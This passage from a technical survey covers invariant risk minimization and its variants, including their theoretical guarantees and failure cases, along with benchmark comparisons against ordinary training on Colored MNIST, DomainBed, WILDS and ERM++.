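Ordinary training did worse than guessing on the test images. Its training accuracy was above 85%, the most that any rule based on colour and shape can achieve, since the best such rule follows the colour whenever the two disagree. The network must therefore have memorized some of the wrong labels. IRMv1's training accuracy was about 17 points lower, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher and within about 6 points of that of the network that never saw any colour.

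The experiment shows that the penalty can steer a neural network away from an easy spurious feature, with just two training environments and no information about which feature is spurious. But it's a favourable case, because Arjovsky and colleagues built the data so that only the spurious correlation varied. Choosing the settings is also a problem, because models that use colour score better on validation data from the training environments. Under fair tuning, the penalty's advantage over ordinary training disappeared. IRMv1 is still in use. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to shortcuts in text classification and states the crucial assumption that spurious correlations vary across the training environments while useful ones stay the same.

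### How many environments the guarantee needs

For the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the target is a linear function of some hidden variables plus independent, zero-mean noise. The learner sees only a linear mixture of these variables and others, which may correlate with them and with the noise in any way. Every observed feature can therefore be part cause and part effect. Under these assumptions, they proved that if a linear representation elicits an invariant predictor in enough training environments that differ sufficiently, the predictor is invariant in all environments.

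The number of environments depends on the number of input features, d, and on the rank of the representation, r, which is the number of independent features it keeps:

$$\text{number of environments} > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

With 100 inputs, the theorem's guarantee requires at least 200 environments if the representation keeps a single feature, and at least 53 if it keeps 50. The environments must also differ in ways that are not redundant, so splitting one data set at random does not help. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer environments may be enough. In the two-feature example, the theorem's sufficient number is four, but two environments are enough to single out the causal rule and the null rule.

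Arjovsky and colleagues call the requirement pessimistic for this reason, and they note that two environments were also enough for Colored MNIST. But that experiment used a nonlinear network, which the theorem does not cover. They hoped to show that each environment rules out some of the remaining nonlinear representations, as in the linear case, but they could not state the right condition or prove that it usually holds. The paper therefore has only experimental evidence for neural networks, the setting that motivated the method.

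### Methods that compare the size of the errors

Several later methods keep the aim of IRM but change what must be the same across environments. An older alternative, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), requires nothing to be the same. It minimizes the risk in the worst training environment:

$$\min_f \max_{e} R^e(f)$$

Group DRO protects against any mixture of the training environments, such as a test set with far more cases from the hardest one. As the two-feature example showed, it offers little protection if a correlation becomes weaker than it was in any training environment. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy was 88.9% in training and 22.3% in testing, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). It is more useful when the difficult cases form their own group in the training data. The same paper cites work by Sagawa and colleagues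 in which it greatly improved accuracy on rare groups in a data set of bird photographs.

The risk extrapolation paper proposes a method called V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\left(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\right)$$

If a rule's error changes between the training environments, a larger shift in the same direction will probably change it more. The colour rule errs in 20% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other, and its error rises to 90% in the test environment. With the IRM settings for Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5% accuracy in training and 68.7% in the test, about the same as IRMv1.

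Equal risks indicate a causal rule only if the target is equally hard to predict in every environment. In the two-feature example, the causal rule has errors of 10 and 20 because the noise in Y doubles. The only linear rule with equal errors is Ŷ = X₂, which uses the effect alone and has an error of 1 in both environments. With a large β, V-REx would choose this rule, whose error rises to 121 when the slope of the effect is reversed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same result for any model of this form in which the noise in the cause and the target changes. The risk extrapolation paper also states that V-REx performs poorly when the noise in Y varies across environments.

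V-REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift. The full set of features is already invariant in that case, so IRM's constraint does not improve the rule. V-REx's penalty on unequal risks can still push a model to do better on inputs that are rare in some environments. The paper tested this on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or shades also differed between environments, and V-REx beat IRMv1 in each. Under the strongest shifts, however, both methods rarely succeeded. In a search over 340 random settings, IRMv1 never beat chance, and V-REx beat it in 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version.

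### Methods that change how IRM searches

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, kept IRM's constraint and replaced the penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the prediction is the average of their outputs. The classifiers are trained in turn, each to reduce the error in its environment while the others stay fixed. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which changing any one classifier alone can't reduce the error in its environment.

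The equilibrium gives an invariant predictor because each environment can set the average to any permitted classifier by changing its own. With two environments, if the second has classifier v, the first can make the average w by setting its own classifier to 2w − v. If neither can do better by changing its classifier, the average must be optimal in both. The argument requires only that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted, so it applies to many nonlinear classifiers. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes this as removing IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers. In the original experiments, accuracy was similar to IRMv1's or better and varied much less between runs. The equivalence does not guarantee that updating the classifiers in turn will reach an equilibrium, and an invariant predictor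 found this way is invariant only across the training environments.

Information-bottleneck IRM adds a second requirement, that the representation carry as little information as possible while still predicting well. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for tasks in which the invariant features fully determine the label, as an animal's shape normally does. The paper's simplest example has an invariant feature that always equals the label, 0 or 1, and a spurious feature that usually does. Any linear classifier that gives the invariant feature the larger weight makes no training errors in any environment. All such classifiers therefore count as invariant when the loss is the number of mistakes, and adding more environments of the same kind would not narrow the choice.

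They differ once the spurious feature takes new values. With weights of 1 and 0.9, a spurious value of 10 would outweigh the invariant feature and produce the wrong prediction. The bottleneck favours a representation that uses only the invariant feature, which takes two values, over a weighted sum of both features, which takes four. This problem does not arise in Colored MNIST, where some images are mislabelled and colour therefore adds information about the label that shape does not contain.

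In linear classification, the bottleneck is guaranteed to predict well in new environments, but only if the invariant features there stay within the range of values seen in training. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that without this overlap no algorithm can guarantee good predictions, because several boundaries between the classes fit the training data equally well but disagree outside that range.

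## Where invariant risk minimization fails

Arjovsky and colleagues showed how many environments are sufficient for their guarantee in the linear case. They left open what happens with fewer environments and whether a similar guarantee holds for neural networks. Later work answered both questions, and the answers were mostly unfavorable to the method.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a classification problem with a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. The invariant features have the same distribution, given the label, in every environment. The spurious features, d_e in number, are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², and both μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each of E environments. If the mixture and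 the representation are linear, and the environments are not redundant, IRM finds the best rule based on invariant features alone if and only if

$$E > d_e$$

The proof for the failing case constructs a false invariant. The best weight on a single Gaussian feature with mean yμ and variance σ² is 2μ/σ². This ratio differs between environments for each spurious feature, but a weighted sum of them, with a weight vector p of length 1, may have the same ratio everywhere:

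$$p^\top \mu_e = \tilde{\mu}\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

These are E linear equations in d_e unknowns, so they have a solution whenever E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. The resulting sum satisfies IRM's constraint just as a truly invariant feature does. It also carries extra information about the label, so including it lowers the training error, and IRM selects a rule that uses it.

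Suppose the amounts of grass and blue sky are two spurious features, each with variance 1. For cows, their means are 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for camels. Each feature varies between the countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both. Suppose also that a classifier using only an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1 misclassifies 16% of pictures. Adding the sum of grass and sky cuts the error to about 1% in both countries and satisfies the invariance constraint. In a new country where the means for cows are −2 and −1, the combined rule misclassifies 93% of pictures. A third training country with means of 1 and 1 would have revealed that the sum also varies, since it would average 2 there.

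With 50 invariant and 50 spurious features, this condition requires 51 environments, while the earlier guarantee required 53. The condition is now known to be necessary in this model. Photographs probably have far more spurious dimensions than there are recorded environments.

More environments help less when the representation can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that behaves well only where the penalty can check it. They draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment, large enough to hold almost all of its examples. Inside the balls, the representation reports only the invariant features. Outside, it reports everything, and the rule predicts as ordinary training would. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

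$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left\{-d_e \min\left(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\right)/8\right\}$$

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, that is about four examples in a million, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. Now take a test environment whose mean μ_{E+1} is far from all the training means:

$$\left\|\mu_{E+1} - y\,\mu_e\right\| \ge (\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e} \quad \text{for every } e \text{ and both labels } y$$

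Almost every test example then falls outside the balls, and the rule makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on all but a fraction of examples that shrinks like exp(−δ²). If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the rule errs on nearly 97.5% of cases or more.

The theorem proves that such a rule exists and incurs almost no penalty, but it does not prove that training finds it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reply in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one, so without overlap it has nothing to compare.

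A network can also create this lack of overlap itself. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Colored MNIST in which one class makes up 90% of the digits in the first training environment and 10% in the second. A representation that encodes only the environment then predicts the label with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape. It also satisfies the constraint, because none of its values occurs in both environments. The network can largely infer the environment from the colour, since most digits are green in the first and red in the second. When colour and environment were strongly linked, IRM's test accuracy fell sharply, and balancing the classes did not help. Guo and colleagues add a second penalty that pushes the representations of same-class examples from different environments to overlap, and report a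 large improvement on these data.

### A penalty that accepts too much

IRMv1 also has a problem that neither overlap nor extra environments can fix. Its penalty tests only the overall scale of the predictions, so it is much weaker than the original constraint.

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary features to show what gets through. The label is +1 or −1, the shape disagrees with it in 10% of cases everywhere, and the colour disagrees with it at a rate β that depends on the environment. In training, β is 0.2 and 0.25. Consider rules that predict ±a when shape and colour point to the same label, and ±b, with the sign of the shape, when they point to different ones. The penalty is zero if

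$$a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1) = a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta)$$

Both sides are linear in β, so a rule that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at all of them, and adding more environments of this kind does not exclude any more rules. Solving for a and b gives four rules. One always predicts zero, and one has a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour and is the invariant rule. The other two have a and b equal to 0.956 and 0.294, in either order, and both use colour. IRMv1 with a large penalty selects the one with a = 0.956, because it has the lowest training error of the four. The table gives half the mean squared error of the main candidates.

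| Rule | a | b | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Original IRM constraint | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, large penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies more on colour than ordinary training does. The paper reports 0.28 for ordinary training in the test environment, but its values of a and b give 0.30.

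The false invariant passes the test because two errors cancel. At β = 0.2, the best predictions would be 0.946 when the features agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The rule predicts 0.956, which is slightly too high, and 0.294, which is too low. The test measures only whether rescaling both predictions together would improve them, and it would not. The original constraint applies to each prediction separately, so it would reject the rule.

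All three rules in the table choose the label that the shape indicates, so they are all right in 90% of cases in every environment and differ only in confidence. The same algebra gives no false invariants of this symmetrical form if the shape's error rate is between about 15% and 85%, a range that includes the 25% used in the original Colored MNIST. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the lower noise, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ordinary training. It did clearly worse only with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

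### Trading error against invariance

No choice of the penalty weight λ can fix the two-feature case, because the false invariant has zero penalty, just like the invariant rule, and a lower training error. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of Pareto optimality. A rule is Pareto optimal if no other rule is at least as good on every objective and better on one. With training error and the IRMv1 penalty as the objectives, the invariant rule is not Pareto optimal, and a better optimizer would just be more likely to find the false invariant.

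To fix this, Chen and colleagues add V-REx's penalty on differences in risk as a third objective. The invariant rule has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the false one has losses of about 0.151 and 0.167. They prove that in every two-feature problem of this family, requiring both penalties to be zero leaves only the truly invariant rules. But the proof assumes that the shape is equally reliable in every environment. If the noise in the target varies between environments, V-REx penalizes the causal rule too, as it did in the example with one cause and one effect.

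Balancing the error against the penalty is also difficult. Their gradients often conflict, so a small penalty weight λ leaves the spurious feature in place, and a large one can stop the network from learning useful features. Minimizing a weighted sum of the objectives also cannot reach every Pareto-optimal rule. If the curve of possible trade-offs has a dent, changing the weights makes the solution jump across it.

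Making λ as large as possible can also fail. Kamath and colleagues started from three environments in which the exact version of the IRMv1 constraint selects the invariant rule, then changed the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. After that change, only predicting zero for every input satisfied the constraint. With finite data, λ has to be large enough to suppress the spurious feature but small enough to allow for accidental differences between environments.

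Pareto IRM first trains on the error alone. It then adjusts the weights of the three objectives at each step to keep them near a preset balance that strongly favours the two penalties. The table shows test accuracy in per cent on the original Colored MNIST and on a version modified to cause the failure described above.

| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1 | 73.3 |
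| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Both penalties, fixed weights | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 90 |

Pareto IRM beats IRMv1 on both, but it beats V-REx alone by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the gain on the modified data seems to come from the V-REx penalty. The adaptive weights improve on fixed ones by two to three points and avoid a long search for the right λ.

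### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can reduce the penalty to zero. For squared error, the gradient in IRMv1 is the average of 2(o − y)o over the examples in an environment. If the network's output o equals the label y on every training example, each term is zero, as Guo and colleagues show for both squared error and cross-entropy. The penalty is then zero in every environment and for every λ, whatever features the network uses. This is harmless if the network has found features that determine the label, but the penalty is also zero if it has memorized the examples with the help of colour or background.

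A network need not fit the data perfectly for this to happen. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, then in every training environment

$$\left|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\right|^2 \le 2L_\Phi\,\delta$$

where L_Φ limits how fast the gradient can change with w. For squared error, L_Φ is twice the average squared prediction. With predictions of about ±1 and a training risk of 0.001, the squared gradient is at most 0.004. The bound has little force when labels are noisy and the model is small, because the training risk then stays high. That was the situation in the linear examples, where the penalty worked as intended.

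Replies to this problem limit the network's capacity to memorize or change how it measures invariance. According to Yoshida and Slavakis, one group prunes the network, and another, in a method called Bayesian IRM, requires invariance of a whole distribution over classifiers. Their own method extends the idea of V-REx from risks to penalties. They square the gradient for each example before averaging:

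$$J_e = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\left|\nabla_w\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X), Y)\right|^2\right]$$

This quantity is linear in the data distribution, so weighted sums of J_e describe the penalty in mixtures of environments. Allowing negative weights extends the mixtures beyond the training data. For example, with two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the worst mixture has a penalty of twice the larger J_e minus the smaller one. One version of the method minimizes this worst case, and another adds the variance of J_e across environments to the sum of the J_e values.

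In a simulation with five causes and five effects, the worst-case version reduced the error in the causal weights by 29% to 72% compared with IRMv1, depending on how similar the two training environments were. Average test accuracy on four image data sets was 68.2% for IRMv1, 69.3% for the variance version and 68.0% for the worst-case version. Most of the variance version's improvement came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training was still slightly more accurate than every variant.

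The method doesn't help when a network fits every example, because each J_e is then zero as well. It also loses a useful property of the original penalty, which is zero for the causal rule even if the target is noisy. In the example with one cause and one effect, the causal rule has J_e = 400 and 1,600 in the two environments, and the pooled rule has about 73 and 148, so either version would favour the pooled rule. The gains in the simulation may therefore not carry over to problems where the causal rule leaves much of the target unexplained.

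However, IRMv1 doesn't always fail with large networks. In the same experiments, which used ResNet-18, a standard image network, it scored 64.7% on Colored MNIST, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training.

### Data without environment labels

Every method discussed so far needs to know which environment each example came from, but many data sets don't record this. In 2022, Lin and colleagues argued in the paper that introduced ZIN that learning invariance from pooled data is impossible in general without further assumptions or information.

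A learner that sees only pooled data, without environment labels, cannot reliably tell which feature is invariant. In Colored MNIST, the colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other, while the shape disagrees in 25% of cases in both. In a hypothetical second version, the colour disagrees in 15% of cases in both environments, and the shape in 20% of cases in one and 30% in the other. If the environments are equally large, the pooled data have exactly the same distribution in both versions, with disagreement rates of 15% for colour and 25% for shape. The learner must therefore treat both versions alike. But shape is the invariant feature in the first and colour is in the second, so the learner will be wrong in at least one of them, even with more data or a better network.

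Environment inference, which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets around this by making an assumption about what ordinary training learns. It works in three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into the groups that make the reference model violate the invariance condition as badly as possible.
3. Treat the groups as environments and train an invariant model on them.

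On pooled Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mostly on colour. The ideal division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then always predicts the label correctly in the first group and incorrectly in the second, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both, so an invariant learner uses shape instead of colour.

In the second world, the method would make the same division and discard the stable feature. The method works if the reference model relies mainly on the spurious feature, which is plausible when that feature is the easier or stronger one. But in the two-feature case of Kamath and colleagues, shape is the stronger signal in training, and a reference model that relied on shape would lead the method to discard it.

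Lin and colleagues instead infer the environments from additional information about the examples, such as when or where they were collected. This requires the spurious relation to change with that information and the invariant relation to stay the same. An analyst may well know enough about the subject to judge whether this holds, but cannot determine it from the pooled features and labels alone.

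### When the method works

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples IRM and ordinary training need to get close to the best rule for unseen environments. Under covariate shift, IRM's constraint does not improve the rule, and it offers no saving in data either, since the bounds on the number of examples are nearly equal for large model classes. With a million candidate rules and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the bound for IRM is about 4% higher.

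If the features include effects of the target or share a hidden confounder with it, ordinary training stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that a version of IRM with a small tolerance ε on the penalty comes within about √ε of the ideal rule. The number of examples in their bound grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance to the ideal rule takes up to 16 times as many. The number of environments must also grow, roughly as n^p for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p.

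Their experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST followed this pattern. The methods did about equally well under covariate shift, and IRM did better in the three versions with anticausal or confounded colours. But in the purely confounded version, IRM's error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ordinary training and 50% for guessing.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, drop the assumption of a linear or polynomial model. They consider all environments in which the distribution of the target, given the invariant features, stays the same. They prove that the original two-level problem, in a form that requires this whole distribution to be invariant, then attains the lowest possible worst-case risk under four conditions:

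1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all possible values of the invariant features.
3. The representation has more dimensions than there are invariant features.
4. For a numerical target, its probability density changes continuously with the target and the invariant features. For a classification problem, the invariant features never determine the label completely.

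A designer can meet the third condition by choosing a large enough representation. The fourth condition excludes the noiseless classification problems for which Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues added the information bottleneck. The first condition matters most, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open when it holds in their general setting.

Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for features and labels with finitely many values. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment, meaning that their values on a small interval determine them everywhere, almost any two distinct environments are enough for the original constraint. Continuity alone is not enough. For the weaker constraint behind IRMv1, their proof requires a continuous range of training environments, and even then the constraint may admit false invariants like the one with a = 0.956.

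The positive results for the gradient-based constraint cover only linear or polynomial models, and they require recorded environments that differ in enough independent ways and enough examples to estimate the penalty accurately. In the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, there must be more environments than spurious dimensions. None of these proofs covers a large neural network trained with IRMv1 on a finite set of photographs.

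## Tests against ordinary training on image benchmarks

For large networks, then, the case for IRM rests on experiments. Early experiments were hard to compare because each new method came with its own data sets, network and tuning procedure. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) therefore introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, and compared fourteen methods on it under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both co-written the original IRM paper.

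### Fourteen methods on seven data sets

DomainBed contains seven collections of images, each divided into environments. They include Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose digits are turned by 0 to 75 degrees. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the environments are different styles of image, such as photographs and artwork. VLCS combines four older collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures of wild animals at four locations.

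In each run, the researchers hid one environment for testing and trained on the others. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total. Except on the MNIST data, every method started from the same ResNet-50 network, already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

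The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the seven data sets under three rules for choosing the final model. The CORAL method makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments.

| Method | Validation on training environments | Leave one environment out | Validation on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
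| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

IRM trailed ordinary training (ERM) by 1.2 to 1.8 points. Under the first rule, DomainNet accounted for nearly all of the deficit, with IRM scoring 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. Over the other six data sets, IRM averaged 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point. CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM under the second rule contradicts this, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no improvement over ERM that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

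The size of the network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by about 5 points on the five data sets other than MNIST. Most of the methods can also tie with ERM easily, because they become ordinary training when their penalty is close to zero. For IRM, the random search drew the penalty weight λ from between 0.1 and 100,000, so the range included settings with almost no penalty.

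### Choosing the final model

The search leaves 20 trained models for each method, and someone has to choose one. Normally one would pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the source where it will be used. Domain generalization offers no such data, so any rule has to assume something about how the test environment relates to the training environments. DomainBed applies three rules:

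1. Validation on the training environments holds back a fifth of the data in each and picks the model with the best accuracy on it. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
2. Leave-one-environment-out validation trains again without each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the missing one. This assumes that all environments, including the test environment, come from a common population.
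3. Validation on the test environment picks the model that does best on labelled examples from there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle.

Colored MNIST shows how much accuracy depends on the rule. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained in two environments and tested in the third, reversed one, where colour agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Test environment |
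|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 |
| V-REx | 10.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 |
| Group DRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 |

Under the first rule, every method scores about 10%, the same as a model that uses only colour. This includes IRM, for which Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% on this task. Colour is also the best predictor on the held-out data, so the rule selects a model whose penalty is too weak to suppress it.

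Leaving out one training environment for validation does not help either, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments. IRM's 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7 over three repetitions, so it may reflect one lucky choice. The second rule does harm when the reversed environment is one of the training environments. A model trained only where colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases learns to follow colour and fails in the reversed environment, and a model trained only in the reversed environment fails in the 80% one. A model that has learned nothing scores 50% in both, so the rule selects it. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy in the other two test environments fell from 71.7% and 72.9% under the first rule to 50.0% and 50.1% under the second.

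IRM is well ahead, by 30 points, only when its settings are chosen with the oracle, which uses labelled test images. But IRM was supposed to learn from the training environments alone that colour is unreliable, and labelled test images reveal this directly. A dozen of them would usually be enough to tell the shape rule from the colour rule, and someone who had many could simply train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore reject the oracle as a valid way to compare methods, and they consider a method incomplete without its own rule for choosing settings.

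The oracle scores show that the penalty can suppress colour more than any ERM setting did. However, IRM's 58.5% accuracy on Colored MNIST is not much better than guessing. On each of the other six data sets, IRM scored below ERM even when the settings for both were chosen using the test environment.

### WILDS and a stronger baseline

Coloured digits and drawings of guitars are unlike the data in most uses of machine learning, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. In 2021, Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a benchmark of ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still lose a lot of accuracy under natural shifts.

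One of the WILDS data sets contains text rather than images, and the task is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by reviewers who do not appear in the training data. *Domain Generalization* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the official results, in which average accuracy was 72.0% for ERM, 71.1% for CORAL, 70.3% for IRM and 70.0% for Group DRO. The benchmark's main measure is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which indicates how well a model predicts the ratings of the reviewers it does worst on. ERM scored 54.2% on this measure and IRM 52.4%, so IRM's penalty did not help those reviewers either.

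Ordinary training also had room to improve. In *ERM++* (2023, published at a conference in 2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues tuned several choices that DomainBed had left fixed. They trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, then trained again on the training and validation data together. They also started from better pretrained weights and averaged the network's weights during training. The averaging helped most. None of these changes penalizes differences between environments. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50.

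| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | VLCS | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 77.3 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 78.8 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| MIRO + SWAD | 88.4 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 79.6 | 47.0 | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 89.8 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 68.9 |

MIRO + SWAD, the strongest earlier combination, keeps the features close to the pretrained ones and averages the weights. It does not look for invariance across the training environments. The comparison slightly favors ERM++, which had better starting weights. Without them, ERM++ averages 67.6%, a little below MIRO + SWAD but still more than 3 points above the old ERM and CORAL. Adding the newer methods improves ERM by around 4 points and ERM++ by about half a point.

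Results from 2025 and 2026 roughly agree with DomainBed's findings on invariance penalties. On PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 81.1% for IRM, 83.5% for CORAL, 83.8% for ERM and 85.5% for Fishr, a later method that matches the variance of gradients across environments. Fishr leads ERM by 1.7 points in that table, but ERM's own PACS score is also 1.7 points higher in DomainBed, at 85.5%.

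The information bottleneck can also be added to ordinary training (ERM) without the IRM penalty. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun in which this version scored 1.5 points below ERM alone on OfficeHome and 1.3 points above it on Terra Incognita. Its Terra Incognita score was 50.3%, compared with the 56.4% originally reported.

New methods also look better when compared with an old baseline. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports gains over the older ERM of 3.5 points on DomainNet, 2.7 on VLCS and 5.9 on Terra Incognita. Compared with ERM++, the same scores are 3.3 points lower on DomainNet, 2.0 higher on VLCS and 2.5 higher on Terra Incognita.

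*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a causal method improved average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three data sets when the pretrained network stayed frozen. When the researchers trained the whole network, with the PACS photographs as the test environment, the causal method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

Pretraining complicates all of these comparisons. The test environment is supposed to be unseen, but the usual definition of the task does not mention pretrained weights, as *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out. Teterwak and colleagues found copies of 7.5% to 9% of sampled images from PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet in a web collection typical of those used to pretrain large models.

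### Whether the benchmarks can reward invariance

A method that drops spurious features can outperform ordinary training only where those features hurt accuracy. In the 2020 first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observed that Colored MNIST differs from the other six data sets in this respect. In the other six, a new environment changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. Many later comparisons leave Colored MNIST out. Teterwak and colleagues used only the five data sets in their table. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the same five and also chooses its models by validation on the training environments.

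In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of many models on ordinary test data with their accuracy under shift. On many benchmarks, accuracy under shift rose steadily with ordinary accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This casts doubt on whether spurious features do serious harm on those benchmarks. If they did, models that relied on them more should score higher on ordinary data and lower under shift. This happens in Colored MNIST, where classifying by colour is more accurate than classifying by shape on ordinary data but less accurate under shift.

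In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy on the line is an artifact of the data sets, which do not contain the kind of shift they are meant to test. On such data sets, a model that drops a spurious feature gives up useful information for no benefit. The paper therefore rejects the interpretation that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, so better ordinary training is all anyone needs.

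*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that, in a suitable benchmark, the non-causal correlation must reverse in the test environment or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The paper also shows that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

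A small example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label y be +1 or −1. An animal's shape gives an invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. The background gives a second feature that also has mean y and variance 1 in training, but mean ky in the test environment. The best rule in training adds the two features and goes by the sign of the sum. Its accuracy in the test environment is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

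where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shape alone has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%, everywhere. Dropping the background therefore pays only if k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Strength k of the background in the test | Shape and background | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 50% | 84% |

On a benchmark with k = 0.5, a model that ignored the background would still do worse than ordinary training. The benchmark would nevertheless look like a fair test of robustness, because the background has lost half its strength and ordinary training has lost 6 points.

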